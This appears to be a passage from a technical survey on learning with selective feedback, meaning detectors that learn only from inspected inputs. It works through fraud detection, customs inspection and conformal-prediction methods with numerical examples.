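Grant and Leslie let the two mistakes have different costs, as in card fraud. They assume that an input's chance of being bad follows a logistic regression model, which turns a weighted sum of the input's features into a probability. If an inspection costs 1 and a miss costs 50, a detector that knew the probabilities would flag every input with more than a 2% chance of being bad.

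Since the detector does not know the weights, Grant and Leslie use Thompson sampling. For each input, the detector draws one plausible set of weights and flags the input if those weights give it more than a 2% chance of being bad. Suppose the best estimate of that chance for gift-card purchases is 0.5%, but there is so little evidence that one draw in ten puts it above 2%. The detector then flags about a tenth of these purchases. After 500 inspections that find nothing bad, it would almost never flag one, whereas random checks would continue at the same rate.

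Grant and Leslie prove that the regret, averaged over the detector's initial beliefs, grows no faster than √(dT log T), where d is the number of features. An earlier method based on confidence bounds had a guarantee that grew with d² instead of √d, but it held for every possible set of weights, not just on average, so the two are not strictly comparable. In simulations, computationally efficient versions of Thompson sampling also beat existing methods. These versions approximate the draw, and Grant and Leslie note that in some simple bandit problems even a small, persistent approximation error can make regret grow linearly with time. They prove that their approximation becomes exact in the limit.

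Revelas and colleagues tested a simpler form of Thompson sampling, which divided claims into 50 groups and learned a separate fraud rate for each. Over 1,000 investigations, it learned the high rates early but the low ones slowly, because it rarely investigated those groups. This does little harm if an insurer only wants to catch fraud, but one that wants an accurate model of all its claims would do better with their randomised selection, provided the formula linking claims to fraud is right.

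*Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* gives two algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. One uses confidence bounds, and the other uses an ordinary regression program instead. The tests involved choosing between language models, where a system has to weigh the cost of an answer against its accuracy.

### Detectors that do not randomise

A service may not want to pick customers for inspection at random, because a regulator may ask why it held one customer's payment but not an identical one, and it would be awkward to answer that the choice was random.

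For the class with one bad input, Raman and colleagues give a detector that counts appearances instead of checking at random. It passes each unfamiliar input until that input has appeared √T times, then flags it on the next appearance. If T is 10,000, the detector misses a bad input 100 times before testing it. It can test at most 100 different inputs over the whole stream, and each test of a good input is a false alarm. In total it makes at most 201 mistakes, about the same as with random checks.

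Raman and colleagues conjectured that any class a randomised detector can learn, a deterministic one can learn too. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, proved this for the errorless case. Their detector makes at most on the order of √(LT log T) mistakes, compared with √(LT) for a randomised one. For some classes, no deterministic detector can avoid the extra factor of √(log T). If the logarithm is natural and the two bounds have equal constants, this factor is about 3 for 10,000 inputs and 3.7 for a million.

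A thief who reads the code of a deterministic detector can predict which payments it will flag. The limit on mistakes still holds, because the theorem covers every sequence of inputs. But the thief could get the full √T payments for each kind of fraud through without inspection, whereas with random checks any attempt might be inspected.

### Choosing the order of inputs

The results so far assume that inputs arrive one at a time in an order the detector does not control. Insurance claims and job applications can often wait, so whoever judges them can choose the order. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that receives all n inputs at the start and judges them in any order it likes, but still learns the truth only about those it flags.

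For some classes, the detector makes far fewer mistakes if it can choose the order in which it examines the inputs. Suppose again that every payment above some unknown amount is bad, and the amount can be any real number. The detector starts with the largest payment and works downwards, flagging each one until an inspector reports that a payment is good. It then passes all the smaller ones. It makes at most one false alarm and no misses, however many payments there are. If an opponent chose the order, the detector's mistakes would grow in proportion to the length of the stream.

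The order does not help when one input among infinitely many is bad. If the batch contains 100 different inputs with 100 copies of each, the detector still has to test one copy of each or risk missing all the copies of the bad one.

Devale and colleagues prove that, for an errorless class, the number of mistakes either stays constant, grows no faster than log n, grows roughly as √n, or grows in proportion to n. The √n rate applies to learnable classes whose rules can single out any one input in an arbitrarily large set as the only bad one. With noisy labels, only the last two rates are possible. Their detectors for the errorless case do not randomise, so an insurer could explain why it investigated each claim.

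### Where the assumptions fail

The 1% rate assumes a fixed number of errors to find, but thieves keep inventing new kinds of fraud. If the detector acquires a new blind spot every 30 days, M grows in proportion to T, and the best rate stops falling as T grows. With equal costs, it settles at about 0.18%, so the service makes 18 checks a day indefinitely and can expect up to 18 misses a day. If a fraud never recurs, finding it by a random check teaches the detector nothing useful.

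The derivation also assumes that one label fixes an error. But only a tenth of the payments on the Latvia–Germany route were fraudulent, so a single check would probably have found a legitimate payment and cleared the route. If the detector needs 25 confirmed cases before it changes its rule, the best rate for 10,000 requests and one kind of error rises from 1% to 5%, and the total cost rises from 200 to 1,000.

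Random checks also need more accurate inspectors than checks on alarms do. Suppose the staff clear only 75% of good requests, as in the earlier example, and spend 100 checks a day on requests that raised no alarm. They would wrongly report 25 frauds a day and find a real one about every 110 days. Even if they wrongly reported only one good request in 1,000, they would report 11 good requests as fraud for every real fraud they found. The service could have a second person confirm each reported fraud, which would add little work because there would be so few reports. This would not help if both people made the same mistake.

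Labels often arrive late, too. If the gift-card fraud happens ten times a day and an investigation takes three days, the detector misses another 30 cases while the first one checked is under investigation. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026), which trains classifiers on simulated records of whether past answers were right, acknowledges that real feedback, unlike its simulation, is late, biased towards some kinds of error and mistaken at an unknown rate.

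Finally, the people being judged may react to the detector. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decision-makers whose model changes the population it is applied to, and who see outcomes only for the people they accept. In *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023), applicants can each alter their features by a limited amount to win approval. The method learns only from applicants who certainly had no reason to alter anything. When applicants arrive at random from a sufficiently varied population, its regret grows roughly as √T, but with a multiplier that rises exponentially with the number of features. With 20 features, a feature vector of length 1 and a limit of 0.3 on alterations, the multiplier is roughly 1,250.

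Disguise does more harm at the payment service than at a bank. A bank that is tricked into making a loan finds out when the applicant fails to repay. When a thief tricks the detector, the service doesn't inspect the payment, so it learns of the fraud only if a random check catches it or the cardholder complains. Harris and colleagues also propose accepting everybody for a fixed period, when nobody has a reason to cheat, and learning from the results. The payment service would have to inspect every request during that period, which would take its staff 100 days for each day of traffic.

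## Choosing which inputs to have checked

Random checks give every unflagged request the same chance of being checked, but some labels improve a detector more than others. A detector with queried feedback can choose which inputs to have labeled. The natural candidates are inputs close to the threshold, because a small error in the threshold can put them on the wrong side.

### Querying the close calls

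Raginsky and colleagues built their detector on this idea. They call it FHTAGN, a word from H. P. Lovecraft whose letters stand for filtering and hedging for time-varying anomaly recognition. It handles each input as follows:

1. It predicts the next input from the earlier ones and, when the input arrives, calculates how likely it was under that prediction.
2. It rescales the likelihood with a function the user has chosen, such as a multiple of its logarithm. A low result means a surprising input.
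3. It raises an alarm if the result is below the current threshold.
4. It requests a label with probability 1/(1 + distance), where the distance is the gap between the result and the threshold.
5. If the label reveals a mistake, it moves the threshold by a fixed step, down after a false alarm and up after a miss. Otherwise the threshold stays where it is.

FHTAGN always requests the label of an input exactly at the threshold, where the distance is 0. The probability of a request falls to 1/2 at a distance of 1 and to 1/10 at a distance of 9. The rule applies to alarms as well as to inputs that pass, so people would not inspect most alarms on extremely unlikely inputs.

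The number of labels FHTAGN requests depends on how the likelihoods are scaled. In one experiment, the likelihoods were around e^−100, so without rescaling, every distance would have been almost 0 and FHTAGN would have requested nearly every label. Multiplying distances of 1 and 9 by 10 lowers the probabilities of requesting a label from 1/2 and 1/10 to 1/11 and 1/91.

### What the √T bound compares

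Raginsky and colleagues prove that the expected number of FHTAGN's mistakes over T inputs is at most

(total hinge loss of the best fixed threshold) + (width of the range of allowed thresholds) × √T

The hinge loss replaces a count of mistakes with a measure that depends on how far each input is from the threshold. It is 0 for an input at least 1 unit on the correct side, 1 for an input exactly at the threshold, and 10 for an input 9 units on the wrong side. The bound therefore compares FHTAGN's mistakes with the best threshold's hinge loss, which can be larger than its number of mistakes. If the best threshold misses ten frauds by 9 units each, it makes 10 mistakes but has a hinge loss of 100.

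Suppose the threshold can lie anywhere from 5 to 15 and there are T = 10,000 inputs. The step is the width of that range divided by √T, or 0.1. (The theorem gives a step of 1/√T, but the proof also uses the width, and the bound depends on it.) The threshold starts at 5, and every input is a fraud with a result of 14. FHTAGN needs 91 labeled misses to raise the threshold far enough to catch a fraud, and at first it requests a label for only one miss in ten. On average it misses about 500 frauds before it catches one. A threshold of 15 would have had no hinge loss, so the bound is 1,000.

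The same bound holds when the detector learns every label, although in this example it would then miss only 91 frauds. The bound also holds with fewer labels because each labelled mistake counts as 1 + distance mistakes in the proof. FHTAGN requests that label with probability 1/(1 + distance), so each mistake counts once on average.

Using fewer labels weakens the guarantee, though. The payment service can check only 1% of its requests, so a typical request must lie about 99 units from the threshold. If the range of thresholds is 100 units wide, the bound for a day's 10,000 requests is 10,000 mistakes, which doesn't rule out a mistake on every request.

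### Labels that arrive without a request

Some labels arrive without being requested, such as complaints from cardholders. Raginsky and colleagues give a second version of FHTAGN for this case, which moves its threshold in the same way but never requests labels. Its guarantee covers only mistakes on inputs that received a label. If the service received labels only for alarms, the guarantee would hold even while the gift-card fraud went undetected. With 100 labels among 10,000 requests and the same range of 10 units, the bound allows 505 mistakes beyond the hinge loss, more than the number of labels.

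The two versions of FHTAGN performed similarly in a simulation of 1,000 noisy inputs whose source changed three times. Raginsky and colleagues defined the 25 inputs after each change as anomalies. FHTAGN made 30 errors when it requested labels, and 34 when it received a label for every alarm and for 20% of its misses. The best fixed thresholds made 44 and 46 errors. But every miss in the simulation had a one-in-five chance of being discovered, and complaints may not be so reliable.

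### The Enron emails

Raginsky and colleagues also tested FHTAGN on about 500,000 emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They merged weekends into Fridays and dropped days without email, which left 902 days. The detector's only input for each day was which of 75,511 addresses had sent or received email.

A program replaced the human inspector. When FHTAGN requested a label, the program compared that day's word counts with those of each of the previous ten days and labelled the day anomalous if the average difference was large.

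| | FHTAGN | Best fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 35 | 96 |
| Misses | 38 | 47 |
| Total errors | 73 | 143 |

FHTAGN requested labels for 91 days, about 10% of the total, and made half as many errors as the fixed threshold, which Raginsky and colleagues chose in hindsight using every label. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The program defined an anomaly by comparison with the previous ten days, so what counted as anomalous kept changing, which favours a moving threshold over any fixed one.

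Counting only the labels overstates the labour saved. Each label also required the text of the previous ten days, so the program had to read 523 of the 902 days. An investigator who needs a cardholder's recent history to judge one payment likewise has to read more than that payment.

### Errors far from the threshold

FHTAGN's query probability never reaches zero, but it can become very small. If the gift-card fraud lies 999 units inside the normal range, FHTAGN checks one such payment in 1,000. At ten such payments a day, that is one check every 100 days on average. A simpler rule that always inspects the 100 requests nearest the threshold would never check one. Staff would learn where to set the threshold for close calls but get no evidence of the gift-card fraud.

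Finding the fraud might not help a detector that can only move its threshold, because the fault may lie in the anomaly score. If the score rates 3,000 good requests a day as more suspicious than the gift-card purchases, any threshold that catches the purchases will also flag all 3,000 good requests.

In online conformal prediction, the record can also look better than the system behind it. This method predicts a set of plausible answers and, like FHTAGN, moves a score threshold after each label so that the sets contain the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a system that chooses among several actions and learns only the result of the action it took. The standard method kept its average rate on target. But when an action's chance of selection could be as low as 1 in 1,000, the sets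 for the action with the least accurate sets would have contained the truth only about 42% of the time, compared with the 90% target.

Rarity was one cause, but the system also chose actions according to the situation, so the recorded results came from situations that differed from the rest. A detector that uses scores to choose which inputs to have checked creates the same bias.

Qiao and colleagues therefore require every action to keep some minimum chance of selection in every round. They exclude upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling unless the designer adds forced exploration, because those methods can let the chance shrink towards zero. A detector likewise needs to give every input some chance of being checked, or its records will have the same gap as data with selective labels.

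### Weighting checks by their probability

Once every input has a known chance of a check, the detector can correct its records. It counts each error it finds as one divided by the probability of having checked that input, a method called inverse-probability weighting. Suppose a detector misses 30 frauds, ten at each of three distances, and checks them with FHTAGN's probabilities:

| Distance | Chance of a check | Frauds missed | Average number found | Weight | Average weighted count |
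|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Without weights, the service would count 16 missed frauds on average, and only one in 16 would seem to lie far from the threshold. The weighted count averages 30, with a third of the frauds at each distance. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.

Any single estimate can still be far off. The one fraud found at distance 9 counts as ten, so finding two or none instead would change the total by ten. The standard deviation of the weighted count in this example is 10, so an estimate of 20 or 40 would not be unusual.

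Smaller probabilities make this worse. Qiao and colleagues prove that the error of their weighted method shrinks in proportion to 1/√(T × minimum chance), where T is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, lowering the minimum chance from 1% to 0.1% reduces the product from 100 to 10 and makes the error about three times as large. They found 1% a practical minimum in their tests but do not offer it as a general rule.

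They also describe a way to reduce the noise, in which a model predicts each error rate and the weighted checks correct only the gap between the prediction and what they find. If the system does not know its checking probabilities exactly, the remaining bias is proportional to the model's error times the error in the probabilities, so it is small if either the model or the probabilities are accurate. The payment service chooses its checks at random and can record the probabilities, so it would need the model only to reduce noise.

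### When a check replaces a decision

FHTAGN makes its own decision on every input, whether or not it requests a label. Some systems can either decide on an input themselves or get feedback on it, but not both. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of safety monitoring for language models, where a lightweight monitor either handles an input or passes it to a person or a stronger model. The monitor gets no feedback on the inputs it handles itself.

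Their method sends a fixed share of inputs, chosen at random, to be checked. For T inputs, the share is T to the power −1/3, which is 4.6% of 10,000 inputs or 1% of a million. Each label shows how every candidate threshold would have done on that input, and the method divides the result by the checking rate. The 4.6% rate is higher than the 1% in the earlier calculation for random checks, where one label was enough to fix each error.

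The guarantee is useful only for long streams. Each input adds at most 1 to the regret. With 100 candidate thresholds, the bound on regret is about 2,460 over 10,000 inputs, or 25% of the maximum, and about 53,000 over a million inputs, or 5%.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that, on the worst possible stream, varying the query rate from input to input cannot improve regret or coverage over a fixed random rate. Varying the rate may help when the stream has a structure the detector can exploit. A service that may face an opponent who knows its query rule therefore has little reason to prefer querying close calls to checking inputs at random.

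Other recent conformal methods apply when the detector does not choose which inputs get labeled. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) keeps the long-run rate on target when labels arrive only some of the time. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers systems that learn the true answer only when their prediction set contains it. Unlike earlier work on this kind of feedback, it does not assume that inputs come independently from one source.

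*Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) uses feedback on flagged anomalies, such as a cardholder confirming a fraud, to improve later tests. The method limits the share of alarms that are false, but not the number of missed anomalies.

### Keeping misses below a limit

FHTAGN's bound weights misses and false alarms equally. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, instead cap the miss rate, usually at 5%, and try to send as few inputs as possible to people. They study out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike a model's training data. For example, a system that reads brain scans for Alzheimer's disease should refer a scan showing some other disease to a doctor.

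Their terms can mislead readers from fraud or security because they call normal inputs "positives". Their "false positive" is therefore a miss, an outlier that passed as normal, and their "true positive rate" is the share of normal inputs that pass.

Designers usually set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, because they have plenty of normal data and few outliers. On a standard benchmark, such thresholds also let through between 60% and 96% of the outliers. The method of Vishwakarma and colleagues learns the threshold from outliers it meets in use:

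1. The threshold starts at its strictest value, so people inspect every input.
2. Once the threshold has relaxed, people inspect every flagged input and a random share p of the rest. In the experiments, p was 20%.
3. For each candidate threshold, the system estimates the share of outliers that would pass. An outlier found by a random check has a weight of 1/p.
4. The system adds a margin for sampling error and adopts the most lenient threshold at which the total is no more than 5%.

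Suppose 100 outliers arrive, and the detector flags 90 and passes 10. Random checks find 2 of the 10 on average. Without weights, the estimated miss rate is 2 of 92, or 2.2%. Weighting counts each of the 2 as 5 outliers, which gives the correct rate of 10 in 100.

The margin is an upper confidence bound, but it raises the estimated error rate, whereas the bound in bandit problems raises the estimated reward. Uncertainty therefore makes the detector more cautious and sends more inputs to people. The margin holds simultaneously for all thresholds and times, so the system can update the threshold after every input without accumulating errors.

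The cautious start takes a long time when outliers are rare. Vishwakarma and colleagues measured it on artificial data:

| Share of inputs that are outliers | Inputs before the detector passes any alone | Outliers among them (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |

The system needed about 354 outliers each time. The payment service receives 354 frauds in about 35 days, and its staff would have to inspect all 354,000 requests from that period. At 100 inspections a day, that would take almost ten years.

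The proven guarantee would need far more outliers. Vishwakarma and colleagues found the constants in their theorem too pessimistic, so their experiments used narrower margins tuned on simulated coin tosses. They also allowed a 20% chance that the margin would fail. At that failure probability, with 1,000 candidate thresholds, the proven margin would need about 16,600 outliers before the detector could act alone.

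Checking fewer inputs at random also widens the margin, because each outlier found this way has a larger weight. With a miss rate of 5%, the system needs about five times as many known outliers to keep the same margin if p is cut from 20% to 1%.

### Changing the score as well

A moving threshold cannot separate outliers from normal inputs if their scores overlap. *ASAT* (adaptive scoring and adaptive threshold; Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses the same inspections to improve the score too. It trains a small neural network on the outliers that people have found and on stored normal data. In the main tests it retrained after every 100 new outliers at first and less often later. It adopts a new score only if that score lets clearly more normal inputs pass, and then resets the threshold by the method of Vishwakarma and colleagues.

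When both methods began with the same score on image data, ASAT increased the share of normal images that passed by over 40% compared with adapting the threshold alone. It started more slowly because changing the score requires a wider margin.

Yamada and colleagues also varied the share of random checks on artificial data in which 20% of the inputs were outliers:

| Unflagged inputs checked | Labels per 100,000 inputs | Miss rate | Normal inputs that passed |
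|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,235 | 4.0% | 86.8% |
| 10% | 39,257 | 4.2% | 87.4% |
| 20% | 46,229 | 4.2% | 87.4% |
| 40% | 59,535 | 4.3% | 87.5% |

Making eight times as many random checks barely changed accuracy. The data did not change over time, and the flagged inputs alone included thousands of outliers. Even the setting with the fewest checks sent 36% of inputs to people, but the payment service can have only 1% checked.

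Tightening the limit on misses from 5% to 1% increased the number of inputs ASAT needed before it began to act alone from about 2,500 to about 66,000. It also reduced the share of normal inputs that ASAT eventually passed from 87% to 50%.

ASAT's proven guarantee covers a different version from the one used in the experiments. In the proven version, the system tests each new score only on outliers that arrived after it trained the score, and it keeps using the old score until it has enough of these outliers. The version in the experiments uses the same outliers for training and for setting the threshold, which could make a new score look better than it is because the network has already learned those examples. The miss rate still stayed below the limit in tests where the outliers didn't change, and Yamada and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

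### Wrong labels and changing outliers

Both methods assume the inspectors label inputs correctly. Yamada and colleagues consider this reasonable for specialists in safety-critical work, and suggest correcting for noisy labels as a future extension. Weighting makes wrong labels more harmful, because it multiplies the inspectors' mistakes along with the detector's.

Suppose the payment service checks 1% of unflagged requests, about 99 a day, and its staff wrongly report one good request in 1,000 as fraud. They make such a mistake about once every ten days, but each one counts as 100 missed frauds because only 1% of requests are checked. This adds about ten misses a day to the estimate on average. The detector catches nine frauds a day and misses one, but the service would estimate 11 misses a day and conclude that the detector misses 55% of fraud, when it actually misses 10%. It would then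 tighten the threshold unnecessarily.

Wrong labels can also make a detector too lenient. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) analyses labels that are wrong at random. This noise makes the prediction sets contain the true label more often than intended when the sets are small, and less often when they are large.

Changes in the data affect the miss rate at a given threshold only if the outliers change. If the normal inputs drift towards the outliers, more of them raise alarms. If new kinds of outlier appear, the old ones distort the estimate of the miss rate. Vishwakarma and colleagues handle this by using only the most recent known outliers, and by declaring a change when the estimated miss rate exceeds the limit by more than the margin. The system can then discard its records and send every input to people again. These additions have no proven guarantee.

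ASAT has an extra weakness after such a change, because its score has specialised in the old outliers. In one test, its miss rate at first rose more than the fixed-score method's, but it soon fell below the limit, and ASAT again passed more normal inputs.

A short record reflects a change sooner but has a wider margin. With the experiments' settings, a record of 5,000 outliers has a margin of about 1.4 percentage points, so the estimated miss rate has to stay below about 3.6% to meet a 5% limit. At ten frauds a day, the payment service would need at least 500 days to collect 5,000, and many of the older ones would probably involve tricks that thieves no longer use.

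## Dividing a fixed number of inspections

Methods that inspect every request the detector is unsure about, or that keep misses below a proven limit, can need far more inspections than a service can make. The payment service can make 100 a day. Each inspection can catch a bad request and also supply a label for training, but the requests most likely to be bad are often not the ones whose labels would improve the detector most.

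### The basic scheme

Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a daily routine that covers most ways of dividing the inspections. Let k be the number available each day and q the number set aside for exploration:

1. The system trains a model on the labelled transactions so far and scores the day's new ones.
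2. Investigators check the k − q transactions with the highest scores.
3. They also check q transactions that the system picks for exploration.
4. The system adds all k results to its training data.

With q at 0, the routine is pure exploitation, which Carcillo and colleagues call highest-risk querying. The model still learns, but only from transactions it already rates as risky.

When the payment service uses inspections for exploration, it misses the frauds those inspections would have caught among its alarms. Its detector raises about 109 alarms a day, 9 of them true, so 100 inspections of alarms catch about 8.3 frauds. If the service sets aside five of those inspections for exploration, the other 95 catch about 7.8, or roughly 150 fewer frauds a year. The loss is smaller if the service can rank its alarms and skip the weakest ones.

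With one missed fraud a day to look for, the five random checks would find one about every five years.

### Ways to choose the exploratory cases

Random choice is the simplest method, but most of the checks go to transactions that the model already classifies correctly. Uncertainty querying picks the transactions that the model classifies with the least certainty, which Carcillo and colleagues take to be those with scores closest to 0.5. They trained the model on equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments, so a score of 0.5 does not mean an even chance of fraud. Only 0.35% of the cards that scored between 0.49 and 0.51 were fraudulent, compared with 0.13% of all cards and 62% of those that scored above 0.99. Carcillo and colleagues also try checking mostly uncertain cases and some random ones, because checking only scores near 0.5 can miss changes far from it.

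The most uncertain cases often resemble one another, and labelling ten near-identical shipments adds little more information than labelling one. The system in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) therefore selects for variety as well as uncertainty. For each item, it calculates how the model would change if the model's best guess about that item were correct, and it treats a large change as a sign of uncertainty. It then picks items whose changes are large and differ from one another. One version also favours items that could bring in more revenue, and another switches to random selection when the model has recently performed badly.

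Revelas and colleagues' randomised selection needs no fixed q because it draws cases in proportion to their predicted risk. At the payment service, alarms account for 90% of the total risk, so about 90 inspections would go to alarms and 10 to other requests. The service would catch about 7.4 frauds a day instead of 8.3.

A contextual bandit, which uses the features of each case to choose among options, can also decide which transactions to inspect. Every transaction is new, so if each were its own option, the system could never try the same option twice. *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* (Soemers, Brys and colleagues, 2018) solves this by using a decision tree to group transactions with similar expected rewards, with each group as one option. The reward is the amount of money if the transaction is fraudulent and zero otherwise.

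One system keeps a set of models, for example 100, and updates each with only about half of the inspection results, so their predictions differ where there are few results. For each inspection, it picks one model at random and follows that model's best guess. This approximates Thompson sampling, and exploration decreases as the models' predictions converge.

### Card fraud

Carcillo and colleagues tested the scheme on 12 million card transactions from the payment company Worldline. The data covered 60 days, with about 200,000 transactions a day, and roughly 0.2% of the transactions were fraudulent. They set k to 100 and q to 5, which was as much exploration as Worldline could reasonably ask of its investigators. All the strategies started from the same training set, and the researchers repeated each run 20 times. Their main measure was precision, the share of the top 100 alerts that were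 frauds.

No strategy that only added exploration beat highest-risk querying. Random exploration did significantly worse, as did a method that picked statistically unusual transactions without using labels. Carcillo and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of fraud and the small exploration budget, and the expected number of frauds found supports their explanation. Five checks a day add up to 300 over the whole test. On average, 300 random checks would find fewer than one fraud, and 300 checks of the most uncertain cards would find about one. Using those 300 checks on cards that scored above 0.95 would find about 70 frauds, each of which is also a training example.

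Adding uninspected transactions to the training data did help. Each day, the system chose 1,000 at random and labeled them genuine, which raised precision by 5.84%. About two of them would have been fraudulent, but the rest were labeled correctly without inspection. When the system also used five inspections on uncertain cases, the gain was slightly smaller, at 5.15%.

The free labels probably helped because highest-risk querying had given the model hardly any ordinary transactions to learn from. Copying genuine cases already in the training data, or creating artificial ones between them, helped less, so the benefit did not come only from having more genuine examples. Precision peaked when the system labelled about 2% of the day's transactions (4,000) this way, and fell beyond that as frauds became too small a share of the training data. In a separate test that counted fraudulent cards instead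 of transactions, the gain was 3.21%, and adding exploration again reduced it slightly.

Labelling transactions without checking them is not exploration, because the system learns nothing about them. It can also make the system more likely to keep missing the same kind of fraud. If each day the payment service misses ten gift-card frauds and labels 1,000 random requests as genuine, about one of those frauds enters the training data as an example of normal behaviour.

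Marfaing and Garcia (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization*, also found no benefit from exploration. They argue that European data-protection law requires a person to confirm a fraud before a company sanctions the user, so a system should be judged by how many frauds it shows to people. On three standard datasets, strategies that chose informative cases found fewer frauds than a model that always picked the most suspicious one. Limiting exploration to the first 100 inspections did not help either, because the system did not catch up until it had found all the frauds. However, every case was available from the start and the data did not change during the test, so there were no new kinds of fraud to discover through exploration.

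Soemers and colleagues report that their bandit found fraud much more often than standard models did. They used a 48-hour recording of 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent, and allowed one investigation every 800 seconds, or 108 a day. Of the transactions the bandit picked, 67% were fraudulent, compared with 46% for a random forest and 38% for another standard model. A version of the bandit that also used unlabelled transactions to refine its groups reached 72%.

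But those two models never changed after their initial training, whereas the bandit learned from every investigation. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of exploring from the benefit of updating. A fairer comparison would have been with a model that updated after each result and always chose the most suspicious transaction. Marfaing and Garcia tested such a model on the same card data, and it was among the best performers.

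Soemers and colleagues also built a simulation in which fraudsters adapt. Whenever an investigation caught a fraudster, the simulator banned the card and replaced the fraudster with a new one, so those who avoided detection survived. Across 125 simulated scenarios, 39% of the bandit's picks were fraudulent, against 8% and 5% for the fixed models. This result supports frequent updating when opponents adapt, but again it does not show how much exploration contributed.

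### Customs inspection

Kim and colleagues had a longer record, with four or five years of import declarations from each of three African countries, which they call M, N and T. Customs officers there inspected nearly every item, so the data also identify the fraudulent items that a more selective office would have let through.

The researchers replayed the records week by week. The simulated office began by inspecting all imports, cut the inspection rate by ten percentage points a week until it reached 10%, and retrained its model weekly on what it had inspected. One version always chose the most suspicious items. The hybrid versions used 90% of their inspections on suspicious items and 10% on exploration, so exploration covered 1% of all imports once the inspection rate reached 10%.

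The table shows the extra tax each version recovered, as a share of the most that any choice of 10% of the items could have recovered. The figures are 13-week averages.

| Country | Imports | Fraudulent | Exploitation only | 10% random exploration | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million | 1.64% | 59.6% | 61.5% | 61.8% |
| N | 1.93 million | 4.12% | 83.2% | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| T | 4.17 million | 8.16% | 15.6% | 56.7% | 57.7% |

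Exploration brought a net gain of one or two points in M and N, though in N it raised revenue but not the share of inspections that found fraud. In T, the version without exploration failed, and over five years the hybrid found more than twice as many frauds and recovered about three times as much revenue.

The inspection records explain the failure in T. With exploitation only, the office made about 411,000 inspections but checked goods from 1,392 of the country's 133,000 importers. The hybrid's exploratory checks alone covered 8,744 importers. About 62% of the exploitation-only inspections went to items that the hybrid did not inspect, and 5.9% of those items were fraudulent. The fraud rate across all imports was 8.16%, so random selection would have done better on these inspections.

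One reason may be that the model considered an importer's past fraud record. An importer who had never been inspected had no record and so looked safe. Kim and colleagues describe one who made 59 declarations between January 2015 and August 2017 without being inspected, although eight were fraudulent. An exploratory check then found a fraud worth $71 in extra tax. The model's ordinary selections caught the importer's later frauds, one of them worth $2,387.

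Trade in T also changed quickly. Two countries had been the main sources of one group of goods, but a third became dominant after 2017. A model that had learned which origins were risky would have been out of date.

Kim and colleagues do not state when the hybrid overtook exploitation. On a year of artificial data, exploitation still did better, recovering 30.3% of the possible revenue while the hybrids recovered between 28.7% and 29.2%. An office that ran a one-year trial might therefore conclude that exploration was a waste. The artificial data may also have lacked the changes in trade that made exploration useful in T.

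Including some exploratory items mattered much more than how they were chosen. In T, random choice recovered 56.7% of the possible revenue, and the best of the other methods recovered 57.7%. Kim and colleagues advise customs offices to start with a simple method.

### Setting the share

The best share of inspections to use for exploration differed widely between countries. At week 120, Kim and colleagues found that it was 1% in country M and 30% in country T. An office that copied another country's setting could waste inspections or explore too little to keep up. Members of the same group later built a system that adjusts the share over time, based on the trend in the model's performance and the amount of drift. On several years of data from four countries, it gradually found a suitable share for each.

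Marfaing and Garcia adjust the mixture by a simpler rule. For each inspection, their system picks one of five selection strategies at random, starting with a 20% chance for each. If the inspection finds a fraud, the system multiplies that strategy's chance by 1.2, and if not, by 0.8. It then rescales the chances to add up to 100%. A single success raises a strategy's chance from 20% to about 23%.

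This rule matched the best simple strategies in their static tests but would work badly in country T, because it counts only the frauds each strategy catches directly. In T, about 6% of the hybrid's exploratory inspections found fraud, compared with 30% of its other inspections. The rule would have cut exploration to almost nothing, even though exploration kept the other inspections productive. Adjusting the share of exploratory inspections requires measuring the whole system's performance, preferably over months.

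More exploration doesn't always lead to faster detection of a change. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) simulates a sudden change that affects 1% of the possible inputs. With a large change and two input variables, the method took about 18 steps to detect the change when 20% of its samples were exploratory, and 25 steps when 80% were. This is probably because exploration is needed to find the affected region, but confirming the change takes repeated checks within it. For small changes, the differences between exploration rates were less consistent.

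### Tax audits that must also measure evasion

A service cannot tell how much fraud there is just from the number of frauds it catches. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has to recover unpaid tax and also estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. It uses targeted audits to recover money and about 15,000 random audits a year to estimate the gap.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could serve both goals in the title. They used the results of the random audits from 2006 to 2014 and treated each year's sample as the whole population. A simulated agency could audit 600 of more than 10,000 tax returns a year. It learned the results a year late, so its 2008 choices used only the 2006 results.

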